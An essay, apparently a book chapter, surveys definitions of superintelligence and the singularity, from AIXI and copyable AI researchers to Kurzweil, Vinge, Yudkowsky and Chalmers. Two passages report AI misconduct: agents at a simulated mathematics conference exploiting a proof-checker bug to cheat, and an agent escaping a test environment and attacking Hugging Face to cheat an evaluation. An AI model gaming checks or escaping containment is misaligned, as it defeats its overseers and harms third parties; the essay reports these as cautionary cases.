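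Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives the simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it updates the weights by the rules of probability. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. It explores when the information is likely to increase later reward, without a separate rule for exploration.

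Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation it requires. Programs can approximate it, and in principle they get better with more computing power. But Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

This theory gives "more intelligent than a person" a precise meaning, and it shows that even an ideal learner needs a certain amount of data. It doesn't show how far people fall short of the ideal learner, or whether any machine that people can build will get much closer. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't include instructions for building an engine. Nobody can calculate the score of a person or of a real AI system. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, which matters little in the limit but may matter in practice.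 AIXI is the best only on average, so an ordinary neural network could beat it on a particular set of tests.

They see a possible connection between AIXI and current methods. A model that learns to predict a huge, varied collection of text does, very roughly, what the predicting half of AIXI does, and developers now add planning. They take this as some reason to think that today's methods could get a long way toward superintelligence, though they say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

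### The argument from copying

The best argument for superintelligence starts with a machine that can do an expert's job, then relies on ordinary facts about computers rather than on any of this theory.

A human expert takes decades to train, and the next one has to start from the beginning, but a program can be copied with everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues think a company could probably run twenty times more artificial researchers within hours by diverting computing power from other work.

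Each copy can also work faster than a person. OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to verify the 166-page paper this way, which is more than 60 years of full-time work for one person. The comparison is rough because it sets hours of labour against hours on the clock, and OpenAI may have had many copies working at once. The machine may also have had an easier job, because Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that three researchers later found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the paper's argument. Still, the gap is so large that even a big correction probably wouldn't close it.

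Copies can also share experience by exchanging complete records of what they have seen and done, or even the adjustments that training makes to their networks. People, by contrast, have to put what they know into words, and others have to spend time learning it. One copy could practise a specialty in simulation for the equivalent of many lifetimes. Its owner could then make thousands of copies of it and switch them off when the work was finished.

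These advantages all increase with computing power. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, ten billion copies could run for every AI running today, more than there are people. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would not amount to superintelligence.

The argument is strong if one accepts its starting point, but its claims about cooperation are weaker than its claims about copying. Human teams do well partly because their members know different things. A thousand copies of one economist might all make the same mistake, and researchers don't yet know how much it helps to give identical models different instructions.

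Bad habits can spread as fast as useful knowledge. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The experimenters thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call for help. So a large group of AI systems may need something like institutions, as human groups do.

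### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues discuss four ways to get from AGI to ASI, which could all happen at the same time.

**Scaling** means more computing power, larger models and more data. One argument for it is that thinking is a kind of search, so more computing power allows more search and produces better answers. But pure brute force fails even in chess, where strong engines need a good way to choose which moves to examine. Giving today's models more time to think about a problem also stops improving their answers fairly soon.

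AI developers may run out of good training text later this decade. Models can generate more, but training on it carelessly can make them worse. DeepMind's AlphaZero avoided that problem by learning from games against itself, where the rules decided who had won. This approach works much less well for legal advice or political judgment.

**New methods** could range from modest additions to a complete change of approach. Current models mostly stop learning when their training ends, and many researchers are working on systems that keep learning from experience. A more radical change, such as chips that work more like neurons, is nearly impossible to forecast.

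One reason a radical change might be necessary is what the DeepMind report calls the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, one of its co-authors, suspects that models trained on human concepts can recombine them but not invent fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with no science from Newton onward, would arrive at general relativity. That seems right, but it may not be evidence of a limit specific to machines, since no person from before Newton's time could have done it either. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, in which the AI would get only the information that Einstein had.

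**Groups of AGIs** could become superintelligent even if no single member did. The AGIs might form fully automated companies or trade with one another in markets. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can listen to ten thousand people, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Once AGI exists, this route depends less than the others on future discoveries. But some problems don't divide into parts, and researchers have only begun to measure how performance grows with the number of agents.

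**Recursive improvement** means that AI helps to make better AI, by improving designs, producing better training data or dividing work more efficiently. Genewein and colleagues think it could lead to explosive progress or fizzle out quickly, and there is no precedent from which to estimate the odds.

### Superhuman in one field

In the autumn of 2026, AI settled several problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

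| Result | Date | Who worked with the AI | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" when an outside force acts on them | 8 September | OpenAI | A 166-page paper and a Lean proof |
| 377 results, most from a single prompt | October | OpenAI | Manuscripts, many with Lean proofs |
| Blow-up in the simpler Euler equations, without a force | 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | A readable paper and a Lean proof |
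| Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations, without a force | 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | A rough paper and a Lean proof |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Alpöge | 17 million lines of Lean |

Blowing up here means starting out smooth and reaching an infinite value within a finite time. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, and a formula estimates how many there are up to any larger number. The hypothesis sets a very tight limit on how far the true count can stray from the estimate.

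Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. There was no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says the code is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

The proof is nevertheless correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people had compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

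By any ordinary standard this is superhuman mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster had already called OpenAI's September result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. De Toffoli and Duede quote him in *After Math* (2026) and ask whether mathematics is now close to being "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. In one way the comparison understates the new results, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers email.

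But the Riemann proof also depended on a human expert. MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. An outsider can't easily tell how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what AI can do by itself, since most needed only one prompt.

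It is hard to say whether the proof meets DeepMind's standard even for a single problem. Mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years, but nobody had organised tens of thousands of them to work on it together for ten years, and such a group might have succeeded. The comparison would have seemed absurd a few years ago, and the result at least makes it a serious one.

There is also more to mathematics than proofs. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the Riemann proof last of the three November results in how well people have digested it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, says many mathematicians see proofs as a proxy for their real goal, human understanding. On that view, an AI that was superhuman at all of mathematics would also have explained the idea behind the proof in a form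 mathematicians could learn from. Writing that explanation may take people years, though AI will probably help.

Under DeepMind's definition, though, ASI must be far better than people at virtually everything. Excellence in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over, even to closely related work. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that settling the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how scientists model the weather or the climate, because they already know from experience what their methods can and can't do.

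Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, writes that the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He adds that it is no longer reasonable to suspect AI of solving only the famous problems that happen to suit it, because the Riemann hypothesis was the one people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

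This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI can solve only problems that look hard but are actually easy. Yudkowsky's "anything you can definitely test" covers a great deal, including much of software engineering, but it leaves out a lot of human work. A computer can check a Lean proof in about a day, while a drug trial takes years, and a government may never learn whether a different policy would have worked better.

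### Is there one scale to be far along?

Many people object to superintelligence because intelligence is not a single quantity. A person can be brilliant at chess and hopeless at judging character. If there are many abilities and no correct way to add them up, it is unclear what "far above" the human level would mean for a machine.

DeepMind's definition largely avoids this problem. A machine that beat the experts at virtually every task would be ahead of them however one weighted the tasks, just as an athlete who wins all ten events in a decathlon wins overall under any points system. The objection applies more strongly to talk of an AI with an IQ of several thousand, and to charts that place a mouse, a villager, Einstein and a superintelligence along one line. It also applies to the Legg–Hutter score, since two agents with the same average can be good at mostly different things.

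A harder version of the objection is that some abilities may come at the expense of others. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, points out that people take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much their brains process. This forces them to summarize the world in a few deep concepts. Machines can exchange huge amounts of data, so they may never need such concepts or develop them. If so, the bandwidth that makes machines superhuman at some tasks could limit them at others.

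Models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human concepts to some extent, so the trade-off may not be severe. Different AI systems could also specialise and work together. But nobody has shown that a single system, or even a group, can be far ahead at everything at once.

### Far above human is not all-powerful

Neither Bostrom's definition of superintelligence nor DeepMind's requires it to be like a god. People often imagine it that way, which makes the idea easy to dismiss. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any machine. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so some events will stay unpredictable. No program can answer certain questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running.

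We can infer little from these limits about what a superintelligence could do in practice. Provably perfect chess would require a search too large for any realistic computer, so even an ASI couldn't play it. But chess programs have been beating the best human players for decades, because good approximations need far less computing power. Similarly, nobody can deduce from the laws of physics or logic whether an ASI could cure ageing. Genewein and colleagues think that for many such problems, the only way to find out how good an approximation can be is to look for one and try it. People should therefore be as cautious about ruling out such breakthroughs as about promising them.

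Time may be the more important limit. A machine could design a drug in an afternoon, but the cells and patients in the trials would respond no faster than they do now. Building a factory or a better chip also takes time, however good the plans are. Simulations could replace some experiments, but they are still not precise enough for living organisms, economies or the weather beyond the near term.

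## What believers in the singularity claim

Believers in the singularity think change will speed up until ordinary expectations about the future no longer hold. This goes further than believing in superintelligence, which might change the world fairly slowly if it had to wait years for drug trials and new factories. Believers agree on little else, because several ideas with different causes and consequences share the name "singularity".

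### From coal to superhuman minds

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration before anyone had built an electronic computer. In *The Education of Henry Adams* (1907) he measured progress by the world's coal output, which he thought had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In a 1909 essay he divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the phase before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, ending in 1900, was followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and then a phase of about four, which would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the limit would come in 2025. The formula is unsound, since it gives a different answer if one counts in months (the electrical phase then lasts only five years), but Adams already had the idea of ever shorter periods leading up to a date.

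The word "singularity" comes from a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before, Ulam recalled discussing how technology kept accelerating and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear how much of the wording was von Neumann's. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage and notes that von Neumann still seems to have had normal progress in mind.

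Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, had written about a technological singularity in *Omni* magazine in 1983. In his 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he wrote that the creation of minds more intelligent than any person's would cause it. He thought that without such minds, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) separates three schools of thought about the singularity: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He complains that people mash them together into "Singularity paste". Each school has a modest core claim and a bolder one. He thinks the core claims support one another but the bolder ones tend to contradict one another.

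### Accelerating change

The core claim of believers in the singularity is that people underestimate how much the future will differ from the past. Believers argue that technology helps produce better technology, so the next fifty years should bring more change than the last fifty, while people expect only about as much change as they have already lived through. The bolder claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including human-level AI, will arrive.

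The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds both. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) bases them on what he presents as a general law of evolution, covering both living things and technology. Each stage of evolution produces tools that speed up the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. In a second feedback loop, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more investment, which makes it improve faster still.

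Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off as its method runs out of potential, but he thinks another method then takes over. Computing has gone through five methods so far, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

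A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose each new method makes computing a thousand times cheaper over 15 years and then stalls, just as the next one takes off. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so in the long run the price halves every 18 months, though not smoothly when one method replaces another. If new methods took longer to arrive or brought smaller gains than the last, the overall curve would flatten too.

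The law depends heavily on there always being a successor. A population of rabbits stops growing when it runs out of food, but Kurzweil regards technology's main resources, the growing power of its own tools and human ingenuity in a changing market, as relatively unbounded. He expects the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain growth only after this century. This is a reason to look for successors, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists at each step, and five methods in a row is a short record from which to infer a law.

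### Is the acceleration accelerating?

In 2001 Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers, adjusted for inflation. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but his line curved upwards. The doubling time had fallen from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966, and then to about one year. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

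To explain this, he assumed that computing power per dollar rises in proportion to what people know about building computers, and that the computing they do adds to that knowledge. If W is the knowledge and N is spending on computers:

rate of change of W = k × N × W

If N is constant, this is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially independently of W, so the percentage growth rate of W rises every year. W then grows as a double exponential, which never reaches infinity.

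Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sees no reason for spending to grow at a fixed rate independent of knowledge. Knowledge presumably makes people richer and so able to buy more computers. If spending (N) rose in proportion to knowledge (W), the right-hand side of the equation would contain W², and the curve would be a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Smooth, finite growth therefore depends on an assumption Kurzweil hardly defends, although he has said elsewhere that infinite information seems too unlikely to accept.

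His recent figures point the other way, towards something slower. In Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the same kind of chart shows a roughly straight line from 1939 to 2023. A dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys half a trillion now, according to his summary in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. He rounds this to a 75-quadrillionfold increase, which works out at one doubling every 18 months. (In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gives the same multiple with an end point of 135 billion. That would make it only about 19 quadrillion, though over so many decades the difference barely affects the average doubling time.)

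Kurzweil also says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2005. This is a doubling every 16 or 17 months, slower than the one-year doubling he reported in 2001. The formula he fitted to his original data implies growth by a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023. By his own numbers, computing per dollar has kept growing exponentially but has not sped up as the formula predicted. The second feedback loop may have weakened, or the early data may have been too sparse to show that it existed.

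Computing is also only one part of what Kurzweil means by progress. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) claims that the overall rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the first 100 years of that progress will take only 25 calendar years. He seems to apply the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the century's total is nearer 15,000 years and the first 100 take about 30. This correction doesn't affect his argument much; a bigger problem is that nobody has a good way to measure a year of progress.

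The closest Kurzweil comes to showing that progress in general accelerates is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps get steadily shorter. He combined 15 lists of key events to show that the pattern didn't depend on his own choices. But the people who wrote those lists could share a bias. Sandberg points out that we have more information about recent times, that recent events seem more dramatic, and that people can easily pick events that fit their expectations, even without meaning to. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, fitted an S-curve to them instead. The price of computing is much better evidence of acceleration than the milestones are, but only of acceleration in computing.

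### Why 2045?

Kurzweil describes the singularity as the period when people merge with their machines, and he expects it in about 2045. His 2005 book divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. The singularity begins with the fifth. Tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect with neurons, and eventually there would be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine".

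In the newer book, Kurzweil predicts that people will add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to their brains and gain millions of times their natural computing power. He told Science Friday that this would feel much like thinking does now, but people would have deeper thoughts and wouldn't have to wait while they typed into a phone. His emphasis has shifted since 2005, when he defined the singularity as a period of very rapid change. In 2024 he described the expansion of human minds and wrote, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity."

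Merging with machines is Kurzweil's answer to the fear that they will leave people behind. He regards future machines as human even if they aren't biological. But he also says that the biological part of the mind has a fixed capacity, while the rest at least doubles each year. Twenty years after the two parts were equal, the biological part would do about a millionth of the thinking. Whether the result is an enhanced person or a machine with a human part would largely depend on how those terms are defined.

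The date comes from comparing computers with brains. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to estimate that one brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second. In 2005 he chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. A threshold of a million times would have been equally reasonable and, at one doubling a year, would have made the date ten years earlier.

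Kurzweil argues that errors in estimating the brain's computing power hardly matter, because exponential growth soon makes up for them. He told Science Friday that he had figured human ability would take about a trillion calculations per second, 20,000 times lower than his 2001 estimate. At one doubling a year, computing power would take about 14 years to grow by that factor. He is partly right, because 14 years is short on the scale of history, but it is quite a large difference for someone who predicts a specific year.

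Kurzweil acknowledges that cheap hardware does not produce intelligence by itself. He favoured getting the software by scanning the human brain in detail and copying its design. Developers of today's leading models have instead got as far as they have mainly by training them on human writing. A forecast of computing power can be right even when its author is wrong about how people will use it.

### The event horizon

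Vinge's school is named after the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from beyond which no light reaches an observer. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all of society's progress so far, so the arrival of something smarter will make the future different in kind. Its bolder claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because only a mind at least as intelligent as the new ones could predict what they would do.

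Vinge explains the change of pace by comparing machines, people and other animals. Animals adapt to problems mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tests changes on real bodies over many generations. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could run such mental experiments much faster would, he argues, be as big a departure from the human past as people are from other animals. They might also create still more intelligent machines in even less time.

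AI was only one of Vinge's four routes to this point. Alternatively, large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge suspected that linking people with computers would be much easier than building an AI from nothing. He had hoped it would be safer too, but came to doubt this because people have inherited a deadly attitude to competition, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

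The case for unpredictability is strongest for what Vinge calls strong superhumanity, which resembles Bostrom's quality superintelligence. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

Even so, the bold claim goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, whose moves nobody could predict without playing chess at its level. But a spectator who couldn't predict its moves could still predict that it would beat an amateur. If we know a superior mind's goals, we can often predict something about the outcome without knowing the steps. This is much harder if we don't know its goals, and that may be a more important source of uncertainty than not knowing the steps.

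Vinge doesn't fully accept the bold claim either. He ends his paper by describing life after the singularity, when he expects minds to exchange information at enormous speed and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also describes what people would see if no singularity were coming. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would have failed to automate the increasingly complex work of design, and the result would be a golden age and the end of progress.

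### The intelligence explosion

The third school began with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine that could design better machines than itself. Its core claim is that technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky, who belongs to this school, notes that the loop doesn't have to involve AI. People with computer links in their brains would probably use their extra intelligence to design better links.

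Believers make the bold claim that the loop of self-improvement would run away, like the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. According to Yudkowsky, this happens when each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to 0.9 more, a single breakthrough would produce only about ten improvements in total before the process died out. If it led to 1.1 more, the hundredth round would contain nearly 14,000 improvements for every one at the start. In the believers' view, progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and would reach superintelligence before it hit any physical limit.

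A 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows how sudden this could be. As Sandberg describes it, the model starts when machines are about as good as human computer scientists. People spend money on more of these artificial researchers, and computing gets cheaper faster as their number grows. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, the number of researchers reaches infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 22. The infinity isn't realistic, but within the model even a drastic cut in funding only delays the explosion. This result depends on whether progress really speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers.

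According to the entry for "singularity" on Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, the affiliated site LessWrong mostly uses the word to mean an intelligence explosion. This makes sense because such an explosion would matter even if technology in general had been slowing down for decades.

### Where the schools conflict

Kurzweil names a year for the singularity and describes the virtual reality, medicine and minds that people will have afterwards. If the bold version of Vinge's claim were true, these descriptions would be worthless. Kurzweil replies that people have "sufficient powers of abstraction" to say meaningful things about that future, though he admits he finds this difficult.

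Kurzweil's curves also conflict with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who predicts the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The trend comes from a time when human engineers designed the computers, and he sees no reason for the old doubling time to continue if machines thousands of times faster took over the work. Kurzweil also expects machines to improve their own designs, but he thinks this will keep the trend going after people can no longer keep up.

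A smooth exponential curve has no special point. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the chart. If something doubles every decade, it is always twice what it was ten years ago and half what it will be in ten years. Anyone who rescales the chart to end in their own year sees the same curve, whether that year is 1900 or 2045.

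Exponential growth alone doesn't single out a special moment. Kurzweil gets one by comparing the rate of change with the fixed speed of the unenhanced human brain, since change that people could once follow will at some point become too fast for them. Sandberg shows that machines could cross a human threshold in this way without accelerating. Their ability could rise at a steady rate and still seem to explode, if people hardly noticed differences below the human level and machines then passed quickly through the narrow range between an average person and a genius.

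Another possibility is a jump from one growth rate to another. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarizes, found that the world economy had gone through three periods of exponential growth. It doubled every 224,000 years when people hunted, every 909 years when they farmed and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The growth rate was roughly steady within each period and jumped between them. If this is right, at least two singularities of a kind have already happened, and a long smooth trend would not be evidence against a third.

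### Nine meanings of one word

Yudkowsky's three schools are still the main ones, but Sandberg's survey is the source of the nine versions that Fisher and Severini count.

| Meaning | What is supposed to happen | Some proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the invention of better technology | Flake |
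| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | Minds far beyond the human level appear | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to foresee | Vinge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, such as posthuman life | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis | Sornette, West |
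| Inflection point | Growth on an S-curve stops speeding up and starts to slow | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in a finite time | Few, if any |

Some of these definitions are similar, but others are nearly opposite. Believers in accelerating change expect progress to keep getting faster, while an inflection point is when it begins to slow. One study that Sandberg mentions fitted S-curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint in 1925, so if the singularity is an inflection point, it happened in physics a century ago.

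Yudkowsky dismisses the idea of the singularity as an inflection point because it is only a definition. A school of thought needs an argument with premises and a conclusion, and naming the fastest moment in history doesn't explain what would follow from it. The same objection applies to much casual use of "singularity".

The philosopher Max More similarly objects that "singularity" is one name for several ideas. He separates accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, and asks whether society could keep the first while avoiding the other two. The question makes sense only if the singularity is not treated as a single event that either happens or doesn't. It is also practical, since governments might welcome faster medical research and still try to prevent AI systems from redesigning themselves without supervision.

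More's distinctions also help in judging the evidence. A reader of his essay pointed out that US productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but only 79% between 1985 and 2020. A reply, apparently from More, concedes that recent decades offer little evidence of a singularity arriving along a smooth curve, but adds that many enthusiasts expect the trend to break. Both points seem right. Slow productivity growth is a serious problem for the view that progress in general has been accelerating all along, but hardly a problem for the view that an explosion will start only when AI can do the work of AI researchers.

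### A singularity without a break

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has popularised a much milder version. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he announced that "the takeoff has started" but thought it was much less weird than one might expect. He predicted that people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. He wrote that in the singularity "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning that people would be amazed by each new ability of AI, then get used to it and ask for the next.

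Altman's "gentle" could mean gradual or harmless. A gradual change could still end badly, even if people adapt to it year by year, and it may be harder to notice in time. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman does say that developers must first solve the problem of aligning AI with what people want.

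Altman writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This is true of every exponential at every date, so it can't be a reason to think that the singularity began in the 2020s. Altman also borrows Vinge's image, saying that humanity is "past the event horizon", but still predicts what life will be like on the other side. His version of the singularity keeps the core claim of accelerating change but is much less dramatic.

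In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said much the same on X. Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, got onto the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman and Musk. He thought a singularity would require an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

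Jackson's test is a reasonable way to judge whether people have lost control of AI, but it doesn't test what Kurzweil or Altman meant. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds to the confusion by attributing to Kurzweil the view that progress will become impossible to predict, which is much closer to Vinge's view. The dispute is partly about the facts and partly about which of Sandberg's meanings to use.

The gentle version is also hard to test. If wonders always become routine, an ordinary-looking world is no evidence against it, while any new AI ability can count in its favour. To make it testable, a believer would have to say how fast change should happen.

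Altman does suggest one measure, the speed of research. He writes that AI may speed up research on AI itself, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and that the rate of progress will be very different if people can do a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month. A decade in a year is a tenfold increase in speed, which would take about 33 years at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling per decade. If AI brought it about within a few years instead, people might still get used to it, but the change would be much faster than even Kurzweil's trend.

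## Which belief implies which, and who holds what

If AI let scientists do a decade of research in a year, some people would call it a singularity even if no machine ever outthought the best scientists. Others would insist that only a far greater intelligence could cause one. To see what each belief commits its holders to, it helps to write all three as propositions:

- AGI: AI will perform about as well as a person across most cognitive tasks.
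- Superintelligence: AI will far exceed people in virtually every field.
- Singularity: progress will accelerate until human history breaks with its past course.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides any claim about the singularity into a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that the acceleration will cause a discontinuity in history. Believing in the singularity more or less includes believing in superintelligence if the quantity is the intelligence of machines, but not if it is scientific or economic output.

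### Testing the links

Superintelligence implies AGI almost by definition, because a machine that far exceeds people at virtually everything must at least match them at most things. But AGI need not come first as a separate stage. AI develops unevenly, so a system could pass both thresholds within weeks once its makers fixed its last weaknesses.

AGI doesn't logically imply superintelligence, since a machine could match people and never get much better. The argument from copying makes it hard to believe that AI would stay at that level forever, but it relies on facts about computers and their cost, not on the definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

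Superintelligence doesn't imply a singularity either. If AI took eighty years to go from the human level to far beyond it, each generation would grow up with machines somewhat better than the ones their parents had. The world could end up unrecognisable without any sudden break in its history.

Whether a singularity requires superintelligence depends partly on whether thinking faster counts as being more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, from a speed explosion, in which they only get faster. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips and double their own speed after every two years of work, measured in their own subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series would fit into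 four years. Physical limits would stop the series well before its end, but even a short run of doublings could transform science without any machine having an idea beyond a person's reach. Bostrom would call these machines speed superintelligences, whereas Chalmers stipulates that speed alone adds nothing to intelligence, so the two could disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived even if they agreed about everything that happened.

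The three beliefs are mostly logically independent, but the story of an intelligence explosion that starts from AGI usually connects them. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) describes the singularity as the sharp turn that follows once AI reaches superintelligence. Someone can believe that AGI will arrive but reject the claim that superintelligence or a singularity will follow.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

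Chalmers wrote the story out as a formal argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. An AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

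1. Equivalence: there will be AI within centuries.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument has the condition "absent defeaters", and together the premises imply superintelligence within a few centuries. He chose long time periods to be cautious. He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades (by 2040).

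Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out, intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, and only beings that had that luck could ask how likely it was. *The Singularity: A Reply*, in which Chalmers answers 26 commentaries on the paper, gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Both arguments matter less now that machine learning has advanced so far without copying either the brain or evolution.

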